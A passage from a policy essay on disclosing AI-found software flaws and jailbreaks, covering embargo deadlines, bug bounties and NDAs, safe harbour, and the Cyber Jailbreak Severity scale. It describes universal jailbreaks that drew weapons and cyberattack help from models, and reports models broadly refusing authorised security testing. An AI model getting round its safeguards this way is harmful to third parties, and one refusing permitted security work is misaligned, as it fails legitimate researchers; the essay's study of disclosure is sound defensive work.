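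The second way is to let users protect themselves. They might switch off a feature, block certain traffic or take a system offline. To justify publishing on day 30 when the fix still comes on day 60, these measures would have to make each day the flaw is public less than about 15% as harmful as a day it is secret. That is possible for a feature that few people need, but much harder for software that most websites depend on.

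The PHP flaws were close to the second case. According to Wiz's timeline, which Willison reproduced, Wiz reported them to PHP's security team on 24 August, and the patch came out on 21 October, 58 days later. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 23 September, two days after PHP acknowledged the report and began work on a coordinated fix. Even with a 14-day extension, publication would have come two weeks before the patch.

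Still, the timeline gives some support to shorter deadlines, since four of the eight weeks passed before the acknowledgement. Pressure during those weeks might have produced a patch in late September. The coordinated fix took 30 days once work began, and there is no obvious reason to think a deadline would have shortened it.

### Can maintainers work any faster?

The theory of deadlines assumes a vendor that could patch sooner but finds it cheaper to wait. That may describe a large company, but it poorly describes a volunteer who already has more reports than they have time to handle.

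Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage. The project received about 20 security reports through the code-hosting site GitHub in its first ten years, then more than 40 in a single month of 2026. In comments that Willison quotes, Craig-Wood estimates that about three-quarters of the reports contain something worth looking at, so he can't ignore them. He uses AI tools to sort the reports and draft fixes, but the work still takes "a huge amount" of time.

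Delays in assigning CVE numbers, the standard labels for identifying flaws, add to the problem. GitHub used to assign one in two or three days, but by August it was taking three to four weeks, most of a 30-day embargo. Craig-Wood now releases fixes with the number marked as pending.

If a project receives reports of 30 genuine flaws a month and can repair ten, a shorter deadline makes the other 20 public sooner without increasing the number repaired. Anthropic's figures suggest the backlog is large. By late November the company had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of those flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Slow maintainers may be only part of the explanation, since a finder also has to check and report each flaw before anyone can patch it.

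Anthropic acknowledged that the new timetable may put more pressure on maintainers. It promised to include a patch or another remedy with its reports where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. The agreement on pace may matter more than the length of the deadline. If the deadline is counted from the day Anthropic sends a report, holding reports back gives the maintainer more time without breaking any deadline. But the unreported flaws stay in the software, and someone else can find them.

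The deadlines also don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sends a model's reports straight to projects that have asked for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This exclusion is sensible, because volunteers would otherwise have 30 days to deal with claims that nobody had checked. Many other people who use AI to search for flaws don't make this exception. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that maintainers are angry at being flooded with bug findings, and that the episode has exposed how underfunded open-source software is.

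### Are AI-found flaws already public?

Some maintainers have concluded that they should drop embargoes on flaws found with AI. The argument began in April 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that had been found with a language model. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, writing that "LLM-discovered vulnerabilities should be considered already publicly known" because a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question.

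In a later message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) also gave practical reasons. So many reports were arriving that the people handling them in private made mistakes and accidentally broke embargoes. Developers were pasting embargoed reports into public AI services for help with fixes. If the reports were public from the start, many more volunteers could work on them.

Willy Tarreau (2026), a long-time Linux developer, replied in the same thread that embargoes now work against security because users stay exposed for as long as maintainers hold back. Tarreau merges and releases the fix quickly, leaving unnecessary details out of the public description. This shortens the secret period by finishing the fix sooner, not by publishing a flaw that has no fix. In the worked example, finishing sooner is the only change that helps at any rate of rediscovery. However, automated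 watchers may still work out the flaw from the fix, as they seem to have done with OCaml, and exploit it before users have updated.

Stanley also passed on objections from colleagues. They said some business contracts with AI companies promise that one customer's prompts won't influence what another customer sees. They also said new data took about six months to reach a public model, longer than any of Stanley's embargoes. And they argued that the AI services were slow and expensive, so calling a flaw trivial to rediscover amounted to saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money.

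The first two objections answer the worry about developers using public AI services, at least for now. They don't answer Bachmeyer's point that a second person can find the flaw without any leak. The third objection does, but it gets weaker as prices fall. Tarreau added that an attacker can make up for a weaker model by running it repeatedly.

In the worked example's terms, Bachmeyer was claiming that *r* is so high that attackers know about the flaw from the first day. If so, secrecy protects nobody, and publishing at once does little harm and brings in help. If *r* is 10% every 30 days, an attacker would know about the flaw for an average of about six of the 60 days before the fix, while immediate publication would expose users for all 60. Two teams found the same PHP flaw in the same month, so rediscovery can be fast, but most flaws get less attention than one in PHP, and nobody knows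 how much slower rediscovery is for them. It is reasonable to assume a flaw is "already public" if a cheap model finds it on the first try, but not if a restricted model needed days of work to find it.

Stanley ended up taking a middle position, advising colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary and to be careful with public AI services during one. The maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses were facing similar floods of reports. In May, Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle added to the thread that they seemed to agree with Stanley's original suggestion.

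### Who should know before the patch?

OpenAI drew a different lesson from the PHP flaws. The company wants to use the embargo on a critical flaw in widely shared software to prepare more of the people who will have to respond. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the company's five-stage proposal.

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
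2. Some affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a workaround, for instance, or a security firm might write rules that block attacks.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP this included the White House's Super Intelligence Force and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.
4. Once the plans for the fix and its publication are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
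5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

OpenAI would choose early recipients by how many others they protect, how long they need to act and whether they can keep a secret. Maintainers would have the final say. Each recipient would get only what its job requires, which might be a list of warning signs for one and a working exploit for another.

In the worked example, a leak has the same effect as a rediscovery, so every extra recipient raises *r*. In return, the people who can block attacks on millions of websites are ready on the day of the patch, or earlier if the secret gets out. Sharing the flaw early is attractive when a few companies protect most users, but less so for software with thousands of small operators, because telling them all is almost the same as publishing.

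Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls much of the PHP response a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, but reports that it broke down at release. Companies rushed to install the patches, and many sites had gone offline beforehand to be safe. Their owners must have known that something serious was coming, and Madhavapeddy showed that an AI agent can use that kind of hint.

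OpenAI's plan sets no fixed length for the embargo. The group would revisit its timetable if attackers used the flaw, word leaked, a public patch revealed it, or a stalled repair increased the danger to users. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long the embargo should run and how to weigh the benefit of early warnings against the risk of leaks. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, argued that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. That is hard to dispute, but trust is easier to maintain among a dozen people than among several hundred.

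### Do jailbreaks need a different embargo?

Deadlines for software flaws don't transfer directly to jailbreaks, even though the same calculation applies. The biggest difference is how long a fix takes, since users of a hosted model have nothing to install. If the company can block the jailbreak in a week, an embargo of 30 days is already generous.

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models needs a longer embargo, because the embargo has to last until the slowest company has acted. Anthropic's exception for flaws that affect many projects at once is a better guide here than its 30-day rule.

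The rediscovery rate for a jailbreak should count every jailbreak attackers find that works as well as the one under embargo, since any that unblocks the same requests will do. Nobody has published a reliable figure for this rate, but it could be far higher than the rate for a single software flaw.

Unlike most software vendors, the company can search its records for other people using the same method, because the attacks pass through its own servers. If it finds any, it knows that the jailbreak is no longer secret and can treat it as urgent, much as Anthropic's seven-day rule does for software flaws under attack. The finder usually can't see those records and has to rely on what the company says about them.

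Early publication could help in two ways in the worked example, but only one of them, pressure on the developer, applies to a jailbreak, because its likely victims mostly aren't users of the model. Even announcing that a serious jailbreak is still unfixed, without giving the prompt, carries some risk if an AI agent can reconstruct the method from a rough description.

Once people have downloaded a model, no fix will end the embargo, and secrecy only delays attackers. In the worked example, the average delay is 1/*r*, or about 19 years at the lower rate and a little over nine months at the higher one. A nine-month delay could be useful if someone uses it to strengthen other defences.

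## Where can an outsider report a jailbreak, and what may they say afterwards?

An embargo can't begin until the finder has told someone who can act. With ordinary software, the finder can usually look up the vendor's security page, and many vendors pay a reward, called a bug bounty, to people who report flaws. People who find jailbreaks have fewer options. The two big developers that pay for jailbreaks require finders to stay silent in return, and most other companies leave jailbreaks out of their reporting programmes.

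### What AI vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of these policies. They took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and search engines for each company's reporting rules. They found no public way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%), and little more than a contact address at another 21.

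Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues split what those companies had written into 422 excerpts and labelled each by subject. Two of the researchers separately labelled the same 100 excerpts and agreed closely. Of the eleven companies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them. But every company that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted reports of it, and nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction, which means copying a company's model by querying it. Vendors seem more willing to accept reports of flaws that hurt them or their customers than of flaws that hurt outsiders.

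The 36% figure exaggerates the problem for people who find jailbreaks, because the sample includes many firms that don't supply a chatbot. Among data-science platforms, 68% had no reporting channel, but among companies that supply models, only 8% had none. Someone with a jailbreak can therefore usually find a reporting channel at the company responsible, though it is less certain that the company will want to hear about it.

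### The main developers' channels

Anthropic runs its main jailbreak bounty through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants look for universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed information about biological threats. They get a set of harmful questions to try and free access to a model with its current safeguards. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

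OpenAI's biology bounty works in much the same way. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got all five of its test questions answered from a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. That is more than most software flaws earn. OpenAI's basic reward for a critical flaw in a core product is at most $30,000, although an exceptional one can earn $172,000 with bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

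Both biology bounties require an application and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which bars the researcher from revealing findings without the company's consent. In July 2026, when Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 after the government shutdown, it opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit jailbreaks without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for them.

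Google launched a bounty for AI flaws in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000, but excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google asks people to report them through the feedback functions in its products. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, directs jailbreak reports to its safety team's email address and keeps its bounty for software flaws. Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

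| Channel | Who can use it | Top reward for a jailbreak | What the finder may say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they take part |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | Nothing about prompts, answers, findings or messages without consent |
| Anthropic's cyber-jailbreak programme | Anyone | None | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
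| Google's feedback functions | Any user | None | No specific terms for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | None | No specific terms for jailbreaks |

### Is there really nowhere else to report?

Outsiders can report jailbreaks to Anthropic. In January 2026, its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form for universal jailbreaks involving biological threats and mentioned neither an application nor an NDA. The May 2026 rules for its public security bounty excluded jailbreaks from rewards but gave an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem, at least for Anthropic, when they complain that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty, or won't sign an NDA, has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak.

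A reporting address is of limited use if nobody replies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response, although xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to "take every report seriously". One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats other reports, or even that nobody acted on this one. But while the jailbreak still worked for other people, Barton-Cooper couldn't tell whether xAI had ignored the report or was still working on a fix.

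Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback functions. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but neither option has room to explain the method behind a jailbreak. Google didn't acknowledge the unsafe-answer report or offer any way to track it.

They suspect that some companies prefer not to reply because a record of the report could help someone sue them later. They cite a warning from legal scholars, as well as OpenAI's support, which it has since withdrawn, for a bill limiting AI developers' liability for mass harm. This evidence shows that OpenAI was worried about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. A company might also fail to reply because its safety team is overworked.

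### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google has given the fullest explanation. Besides the familiar points about the user's own session and the endless supply of jailbreaks, Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, named two practical problems. Staff find it hard to assess a jailbreak's impact. It can also be hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.

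Brown and Jaycox also wrote that AI reports in general are hard to check because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. When staff fail to reproduce a result, they can't tell whether the report is mistaken or the problem appears once in a hundred attempts. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) defended the feedback functions on the grounds that they automatically record details Google's staff need to diagnose the model's behaviour, such as the model version and the user's context.

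The biology bounties avoid several of these problems by defining success in advance. OpenAI's five questions give its staff a fixed test of impact, and they can run a prompt several times to see how often it works. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) already requires attacks that hijack a user's AI agent through hidden instructions to work at least half the time. Google could do something similar for jailbreaks.

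Duplicates are harder to deal with because two prompts with different wording may exploit the same weakness. A company can pay only the first person to pass its test, as OpenAI offered to do in April, but later finders then have less reason to report what they find. Still, at least one organisation thinks it can sort and price jailbreaks. 0DIN, a bounty programme covering many models, lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 in its *Program Scope* for bypassing a model's guardrails.

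Companies have good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, because people can keep finding new ones. In the first year of its bounty, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led to a change. An open offer to pay for jailbreaks could bring in far more reports, many of them trivial, such as OpenAI's example of a prompt that makes a model use rude language. A company could limit its programme to serious jailbreaks, but this requires an agreed way to grade them.

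None of this justifies leaving the finder of a serious jailbreak with no way to describe it to Google. A form could ask for much of the information that the feedback functions collect. Longpre and Appel propose one that covers the system, the time, how to reproduce the problem and how often it occurs.

OpenAI's public safety bounty allows exceptions for flaws that create a direct path to "user harm" and have a specific remedy. But the likely victims of a weapons jailbreak may never have used ChatGPT, so it's unclear whether the exceptions cover the most serious cases.

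### What the secrecy protects

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. They also can't reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

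Anthropic's stated purpose for the NDA is to "protect Program confidentiality", which doesn't explain why the programme needs to be confidential. There are some good reasons for it, though. The test questions point to the information Anthropic considers most dangerous, and details of a classifier could help attackers evade it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that someone could misuse a jailbreak published before it is fixed. Even after the fix, the same prompt might work on another company's model or help someone find a variation that still works.

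These reasons don't justify a permanent ban on disclosing that a universal jailbreak existed, when the company learned of it and how long the fix took. Customers and regulators could use those facts to judge the company, while attackers would learn little from them once the fix was in place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

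They argue that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because the shutdown of Fable 5 put it under pressure, not because biological jailbreaks are more dangerous. The timing fits, since Anthropic announced the cyber programme on the day the government lifted its restrictions. But the risks also differ, because someone can often patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, while instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous after the company has blocked the prompt. This is a strong reason to keep the model's answers secret permanently, but not to hide how long the company took to respond.

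Strict secrecy can also discourage the reports that companies want. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many people who find jailbreaks publish them on the social network X instead. If an NDA leads even a few serious finders to do that, it causes the early publication it was meant to prevent.

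Google's general approach is less restrictive. Anyone who wants a reward must give Google time to fix a flaw before publishing, but Brown and Jaycox say that "we buy bugs, not silence" and that Google doesn't try to control what people disclose. This is little help to people who find jailbreaks, because Google doesn't buy them. None of the five developers appears to both pay for a jailbreak and let the finder publish it after a fix.

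### Can a finder warn other companies?

Suppose a researcher in Anthropic's biology bounty finds a universal jailbreak that also works on OpenAI's models. If it were a software flaw, Anthropic would want the researcher to tell both companies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025, Anthropic asks for a separate report to each affected organisation. In its May 2026 bounty rules, it also says it will "never attempt to restrict" reports of similar flaws in other companies' services.

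But neither set of rules covers jailbreaks. The biology bounty's own terms forbid participants to reveal a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent. Read literally, this stops the researcher from warning OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether someone who tries the same method on OpenAI's model and reports the result has revealed Anthropic's jailbreak or made a separate discovery.

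The researcher could ask for permission, or Anthropic could pass on the warning itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share this kind of information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Without such figures, a researcher can't tell whether the other members are likely to have heard about the jailbreak. Developers outside the agreement may not hear about it at all.

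The same problem arises if the researcher wants to tell a government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify the appropriate US officials of significant jailbreaks. That gives officials some information, but Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and the researcher still needs its consent to contact officials directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to allow disclosure to governments and other affected developers.

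Anthropic already lets researchers in its cyber programme report the same jailbreak to other companies. It could add this exception to its biology bounty with little downside beyond a slightly higher risk of a leak.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

To test for jailbreaks, a researcher has to ask a model for things that its developer forbids. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this breaks companies' usage policies, so the researcher could lose an account or face legal action. Longpre and Appel add that terms of service often contain broad bans, for example on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which a company could apply to ordinary safety testing. They worry mainly that researchers will avoid this work, or keep quiet about what they find, because they can't tell what a company will tolerate.

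The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action and account bans. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of those that mentioned AI included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest.

A safe-harbour promise may not protect someone who finds a jailbreak. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the rules of its public security bounty, but those rules put jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic also decides "in our sole determination" whether the researcher acted in good faith, and the safe-harbour clause doesn't mention account bans. Participants in the biology bounty are in a clearer position because Anthropic gives them a version of the model and permission to test it, in effect in exchange for their silence.

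Longpre and Appel summarise a stronger proposal from *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security. A developer would publish rules of engagement for researchers and commit not to take legal action without evidence that someone had broken those rules. The paper includes legal wording that companies can adopt. It also recommends that companies accept reports about safety as well as security, and allow anonymous reports.

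This would give researchers more certainty than a promise that depends on the company's opinion of their motives. A criminal could still pretend to be a researcher, but the company would keep the right to act against anyone who broke the rules. Much would depend on those rules. Anthropic tells people who find software flaws to exploit them no more than necessary to prove they exist. For jailbreaks, it would have to decide how much harmful material a tester may draw out of a model, because one alarming sentence may prove nothing and a complete set of instructions is dangerous to possess.

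A company's promise also can't bind a prosecutor or another company, so some researchers want protection in law. So far, US states have concentrated on regulating developers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills across seven states, including four bills that had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills don't make researchers liable, but they also don't give a safe harbour to people who use an advanced model for authorised security research.

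Those people may be using a model to test a client's network, for instance, rather than looking for jailbreaks. Disclose.io worries that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse any request that looks like one, without checking whether the user has permission. These laws deal with catastrophes, and in California and several other states the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io argues that developers will still restrict any capability that could in theory cause such harm, including capabilities that legitimate testers need.

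Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before legislators drafted the bills. The refusals can be broad. With its safeguards for Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block hacking, security testing and bug-bounty work until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. A safe harbour against lawsuits wouldn't fix this, because the model would still refuse the researcher's requests.

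Connecticut's law comes closest to recognising the distinction researchers care about, between an authorised test and an attack. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner has granted, so an authorised test doesn't count. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states but points out that it is only a definition, so a developer can still treat an authorised test as misuse.

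### Evaluators' own rules

Independent evaluators, organisations that test other companies' models, can publish their own rules for what they will disclose and when, without waiting for developers to improve their terms. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, it requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find.

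Under its policy, Transluce generally won't delay publication of a universal jailbreak in a publicly available model for more than 60 days after notifying the developer. It will agree to a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn companies that host the affected model and other developers whose models could have the same weakness. A researcher under an NDA in one of the biology bounties may not be free to publish or to warn other companies.

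The time limit doesn't commit Transluce to publishing a working attack. Transluce withholds information that would mainly help attackers, and it may also withhold some of its test prompts. If it published all of them, a developer could block those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, and Transluce would have no unpublished prompts left to check the fix.

Transluce may withhold advance notice from a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to protect researchers, but publishing a working prompt without warning would mostly hurt people other than the developer.

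The largest exception covers evaluations that depend on special access to a model. A developer may require an NDA in return for that access, which Transluce says could prevent it from following its own policy. The evaluators who can test a model most thoroughly may therefore be the least free to report what they find. Special access also doesn't guarantee that developers will act on the findings. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't promise to act.

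## How is the danger of a jailbreak graded, and by whom?

Developers and testers argue over a jailbreak's severity because it affects how the developer has to respond. A company can fix a trivial jailbreak in a routine update and tell nobody. For a serious one, it may have to work urgently on a fix, warn rival developers and notify a government, which may then restrict the model. Severity also affects how much secrecy makes sense, since publishing a harmless jailbreak hurts nobody.

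Companies can't avoid these decisions by eliminating jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. Many jailbreaks are harmless. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some innocent requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and a jailbreak may unlock only the innocent requests.

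The US government restricted Fable 5 after a report of a jailbreak. When it lifted the restrictions, Anthropic wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Developers therefore had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act.

### How software flaws are scored

For nearly two decades, software companies have had a common standard for grading security flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, owns the standard. In *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, Intigriti considers CVSS still the right tool for many security flaws in AI products, but a poor fit for AI safety. CVSS mainly measures damage to computer systems and their data, whereas the harm from a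 jailbreak comes from what the user does with the model's answer.

Even for software, a severity score is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS severity scores and now uses a decision framework called SSVC. A CVSS score alone doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

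### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It had worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks and scores them on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
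| Breadth | How many attack tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

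The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A prompt that someone has posted publicly, and that switches off the model's safeguards for a wide range of attacks, would be CJS-4. A basic database attack of the kind that ordinary tutorials teach would be CJS-0.

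A jailbreak with zero capability gain is graded CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. For any other jailbreak, the assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. The assessor may raise it, for example, if a single answer is dangerous enough by itself, such as one revealing an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix will be available soon, or if the jailbreak is worse in combination with other unfixed ones.

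Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

To score capability gain, an assessor must judge the quality of the model's answers. The score falls if many answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful ones. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *JADES* that existing methods often misjudge even whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Their method splits a harmful question into weighted parts, scores the answer to each part and combines the scores. For cyberattacks, an assessor can also run the model's code on an isolated machine to see whether it works.

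### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale by imagining someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds Log4Shell at different times. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a critical flaw in Log4j, a component that a huge number of programs use to log their activity.

Under the example's assumption that no other tool could find Log4Shell in December 2021, the capability gain is large. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, but the assessor could still raise the final level because the flaw was so dangerous. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero even though the model has done the same thing. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak gets a rating of CJS-0.

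A jailbreak's grade can therefore fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak, because other tools become as capable. This gives developers a reason to regrade old jailbreaks and publish details that no longer help attackers. But the grade can rise if the same technique works on a newer, more capable model, so developers should check whether it does before publishing.

### Should secrecy lower the score?

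A jailbreak can score zero for discoverability because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. If the reporter publishes it, the discoverability score rises to the maximum, and the overall level may rise too. A private report may therefore give the developer less reason to hurry than a prompt posted online. If a company also used the scale to set rewards, researchers who report privately could earn less than those who publish.

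This rule is defensible because a secret jailbreak is less dangerous today than a public one, and a company with several jailbreaks to fix should start with the ones attackers already have. Anthropic says discoverability and ease of weaponization measure how quickly a jailbreak could become a real-world problem.

But keeping a jailbreak secret doesn't stop others from finding it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Under the draft, a jailbreak found that quickly could still score zero for discoverability if the finder kept it secret. It would be better to score how long another skilled team would need to find it.

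Another option is to give two scores, as software security does with CVSS and EPSS. One would measure what the jailbreak can do, and the other the chance that attackers have it. Publication would then change only the second. The bounty programme 0DIN already has a score that ignores publicity. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

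*BV* is the share of tested companies whose models are affected, *BM* is the share of tested models affected, and *RT* is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works. *FD* reflects how dangerous the answers are. All four run from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that gets the most dangerous possible answers on every subject would score about 6.5 if it worked on only one of 31 models from five companies, and 10 if it worked on all 31.

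Anthropic's four axes don't directly measure how many companies a jailbreak affects, although that number matters a good deal when deciding whom to warn. 0DIN's formula has no term for what attackers could already do without the jailbreak.

### Which tools count as already available?

Because zero capability gain ends the scoring, the choice of comparison is very important. Suppose two assessors agree that a jailbreak works on many tasks, needs only one prompt and is already public. The jailbreak keeps all its points from the other axes if an assessor gives it the lowest score above zero for capability gain, but it becomes CJS-0 if the assessor gives it zero.

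They could easily disagree. The draft compares a jailbreak with the tools and information attackers already have, and Anthropic's earlier outline of the scale includes weaker AI models among those tools. Neither makes clear whether to count help that a rival's model gives only after someone jailbreaks it. This matters because safeguards vary so much. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions. Testers broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 could score zero, so one company's weak safeguards would make jailbreaks of other companies' models look less serious.

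Anthropic has a stake in whether jailbreaks are graded against what other tools can already do, since it defended Fable 5 after the June shutdown partly by showing that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Still, without such a comparison, a company would have to treat a jailbreak that reveals textbook material as an emergency. Assessors could at least list the tools they used for comparison and date the score, so that others could repeat the test.

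The scale also gives little weight to where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can control a company's live systems. A developer may not know what access each customer has given the model, so customers would have to assess that risk themselves. Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, since few organisations adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances.

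### Should developers grade their own models?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by rules they don't publish. A jailbreak in one company's top category may hardly concern another company. Developers also often boast that their models withstand outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down a successful attack.

The CJS rule against lowering a score gives only limited protection, because the company itself chooses the four scores that determine the total. A company that wants a low grade can't override the total, but it can score the capability gain as zero.

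It makes sense for the developer to make the first assessment, because it can test the model with and without safeguards and search its records for attacks. Finders can be biased too, especially if a higher grade brings them more money or attention. But these are not good reasons to give the developer the final decision.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a grading rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would count overrides in its published statistics so that readers could see whether it routinely rejected outside advice.

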